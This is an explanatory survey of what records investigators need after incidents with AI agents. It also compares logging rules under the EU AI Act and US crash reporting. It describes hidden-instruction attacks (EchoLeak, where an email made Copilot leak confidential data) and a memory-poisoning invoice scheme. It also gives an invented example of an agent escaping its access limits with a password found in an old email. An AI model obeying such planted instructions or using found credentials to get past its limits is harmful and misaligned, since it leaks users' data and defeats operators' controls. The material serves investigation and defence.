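For AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the 2025 framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, starts with possible causes and works back to the records that could confirm them. It has three groups of causes:

- **System factors** come from development. They include training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
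- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions for the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's files. The framework would lead an investigator to records such as these:

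| Type of factor | Possible cause | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The system prompt tells the agent to remove unused files | System prompt, scaffolding logs, history of changes |
| Contextual | The request was ambiguous, or a document contained hidden instructions | Customer's request, everything the agent read, the state of its tools |
| Cognitive error | The agent overlooked a note marked "keep" | Reasoning trace, actions, time stamps |

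A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat, but it does not always match the process that produced the model's actions.

The framework's case study is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it, but the public accounts don't explain why the assistant complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the reasoning trace to determine which happened, and the details of Microsoft's fix to judge whether it addressed that cause.

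The framework also calls for records of each tool's state before, during and after use, because even a complete log of the agent can omit relevant facts about its tools. For example, screenshots logged while an agent uses a browser may not show that somebody accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session.

### Attacks on agents

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to attacks on agents. Two editors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. Each expert wrote about their own field and did not necessarily endorse the rest, so the paper does not show how many wanted any particular record.

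Their additions include everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, messages between agents, and the chain of people and agents that passed on a task. They also distinguish the tools and freedom an agent had from those it used in the incident.

Investigators need records of what an agent saves to memory, because an attack can start long before it does any damage. Suppose a malicious document in March causes an agent to save the note "send invoices to this address", and the agent sends an invoice there in November. The November log shows only that the agent followed its own note, so an investigator needs the March record to find where the instruction came from.

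Logs can also record actions without their meaning. The entry "Clicked at this point on the page" is accurate but of little use to an investigator who doesn't know that the button there approved a payment. Pustozerova and colleagues want records that connect such events to their meaning, which they consider an open research problem.

### A record of every attempt

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a minimum record with one row for each attempt an agent makes at a task. This invented example follows an agent looking for a missing file:

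| Attempt | What happens | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches the project folder and finds nothing | Ordinary continuation |
| 2 | It tries another customer's folder, but the system refuses access | Blocked attempt outside its limits |
| 3 | It issues a stop command, which the surrounding software ignores | Continuation, with a failed attempt to stop |
| 4 | It opens the folder with a password from an old email | Escape from its limits |

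An incident report might mention only the fourth attempt, but the full record shows that one barrier worked and that the agent tried to stop. Similarly, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, failed because of a configuration error, and then tried to give up seven more times.

Each row also includes whether the task was possible within the limits, how many attempts the agent was allowed and whether it knew that number. Blocked attempts matter because the chance of an escape on any attempt has two parts:

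chance of escape = chance of trying to cross the limit × chance that the environment lets it through

A log of only successful escapes would look the same for an agent that tries to escape in 10% of runs and succeeds in a fifth of those as for one that tries in 2% of runs and always succeeds. Both agents escape in 2% of runs, but the first agent's behaviour needs more work, while the second needs better barriers.

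Stopping matters because the risk builds up over repeated attempts. If the chances stay constant, the formula is:

chance of escape within K attempts = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)<sup>K</sup>]

where e is the chance of escape on each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason, including an escape. With a 2% chance of escape and no other way to end, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of an escape. If the agent also has an 8% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, that falls to 20%.

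Bouke checked 22 incident reports from 2025 and 2026 against these needs. Nine did not make clear whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, and five gave no information about whether it stopped. The reports did not count the blocked attempts before a successful one. A second reader agreed with the first in only 55% of cases on whether the task was possible. They disagreed mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

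The proposed record has a category for endings that fit none of the others, and every row points to the raw data, so an investigator can look for events the categories miss. But it measures escapes against the limits an operator has set, so an agent that deletes the wrong files with valid permission has not escaped, and the record might count its task as an approved completion. Bouke also acknowledges that the audit favours information Bouke's own model requires.

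### Privacy and services that keep no data

The records that best explain an agent's mistake are often the most private. A complete log of an agent that handles email contains messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but nobody knows in advance which messages an investigator will need.

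*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as making purchases. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A 30-day limit would have been too short for OpenAI's Medicare incident, which the company documented 54 days after the breach.

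OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store requests and answers unless the law requires it. A hospital might choose this so that the provider has no copy of its data that could be stolen. If the hospital's agent then deletes a patient's file, the provider cannot reconstruct what happened, so investigators have to rely on whatever records the hospital kept.

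As a compromise, the customer could store the full log while the provider keeps only a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any changes. The provider could also keep the time, model version and tool name for each call, which would show, for example, that the agent called a delete command at 14:07 but not why.

A record can be kept without being published. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using broad categories instead of free text in public reports, and giving courts and investigators more detail. The categories have to be broad enough that each contains several incidents. If only one hospital in a region uses an agent to schedule transplants, a report of "hospital, transplants, scheduling agent" identifies it. Attackers might also cause an incident on purpose to force the victim to disclose confidential information.

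### How far to trust stated needs

Accident investigators know which records they have lacked, so their requests are good evidence of problems with access, format and missing time stamps. But they can ask only for records they can imagine. For example, the police officers who never request a manufacturer's data because they don't know it exists wouldn't mention it in a survey either.

Incentives also affect what investigators and developers say they need. Investigators have little reason to ask for less data because they don't pay to store it. Developers do, and they may also worry that the log will be used in court. Agreement between two proposals is weaker evidence when one builds on the other, as Pustozerova and colleagues' proposal builds on the 2025 framework.

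Researchers could test a stated need by giving teams of investigators the same solved incident with different records removed. If 18 of 20 teams found the cause with the reasoning trace and 17 of 20 found it without, the trace added little in that case, even if many experts had asked for it. None of these proposals includes such a test. Macrae's simulated investigation could come closest if the team varied which records participants received.

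### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring of the system, both by its provider after sale and by the organisation that uses it. The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems.

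Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, and that six months may be too short for an attack that develops slowly. The invoice attack took eight months, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the March log.

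These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars are largely exempt because separate vehicle-approval law covers them.

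Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues say this duty starts on 2 August 2026, which would be more than a year before companies have to keep logs that could explain such incidents. This duty also depends on harm, so a provider does not have to report that an attacker took control of an agent if the attacker caused no serious harm.

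### The American crash order and voluntary standards

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021 and has amended it since. The order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact, but it does not govern what their cars record.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. Buyers can use the levels to specify what a system must provide, and assessors can use them to measure existing systems. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote the standard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that had reached the draft stage by 2025.

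Practical guidance is sparse. The University of York's Body of Knowledge on the safety of autonomous systems includes an objective to support accident investigation. In September 2025, the practical guidance in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents* still read "To be determined".

### Needs the rules meet

| Rule | Needs it meets | Needs it leaves out | Does it cover events outside its own list? |
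|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Standard fields for agents; longer storage | Potentially, but the developer chooses the events |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Reports to an authority | Near misses; attacks without serious harm | It covers unforeseen causes, but only of serious harm |
| US crash order | Crash reports to a regulator | Near misses; any duty to record data | It covers unforeseen causes, but only of crashes |
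| Car recorder rules | Fixed data fields around a trigger | Most pedestrian collisions and near misses | Only if the event sets off a listed trigger |
| IEEE 7001 | A scale for transparency to investigators | Legal force | Depends on what the system stores |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | A common approach to logging | Legal force | Depends on what the system stores |

Article 12 comes closest to covering unanticipated events because it describes what logs are for instead of listing triggers. A developer still has to turn that purpose into a list of events. If regulators interpret the article as requiring a general record of inputs and actions, logs will capture more unanticipated events but conflict more sharply with privacy.

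The American order covers some undetected events because its original definition of a crash includes an impact that allegedly caused injury or damage. A company might therefore have to report a cyclist's allegation of a contact that its robotaxi never registered, even though the sensor data would be missing.
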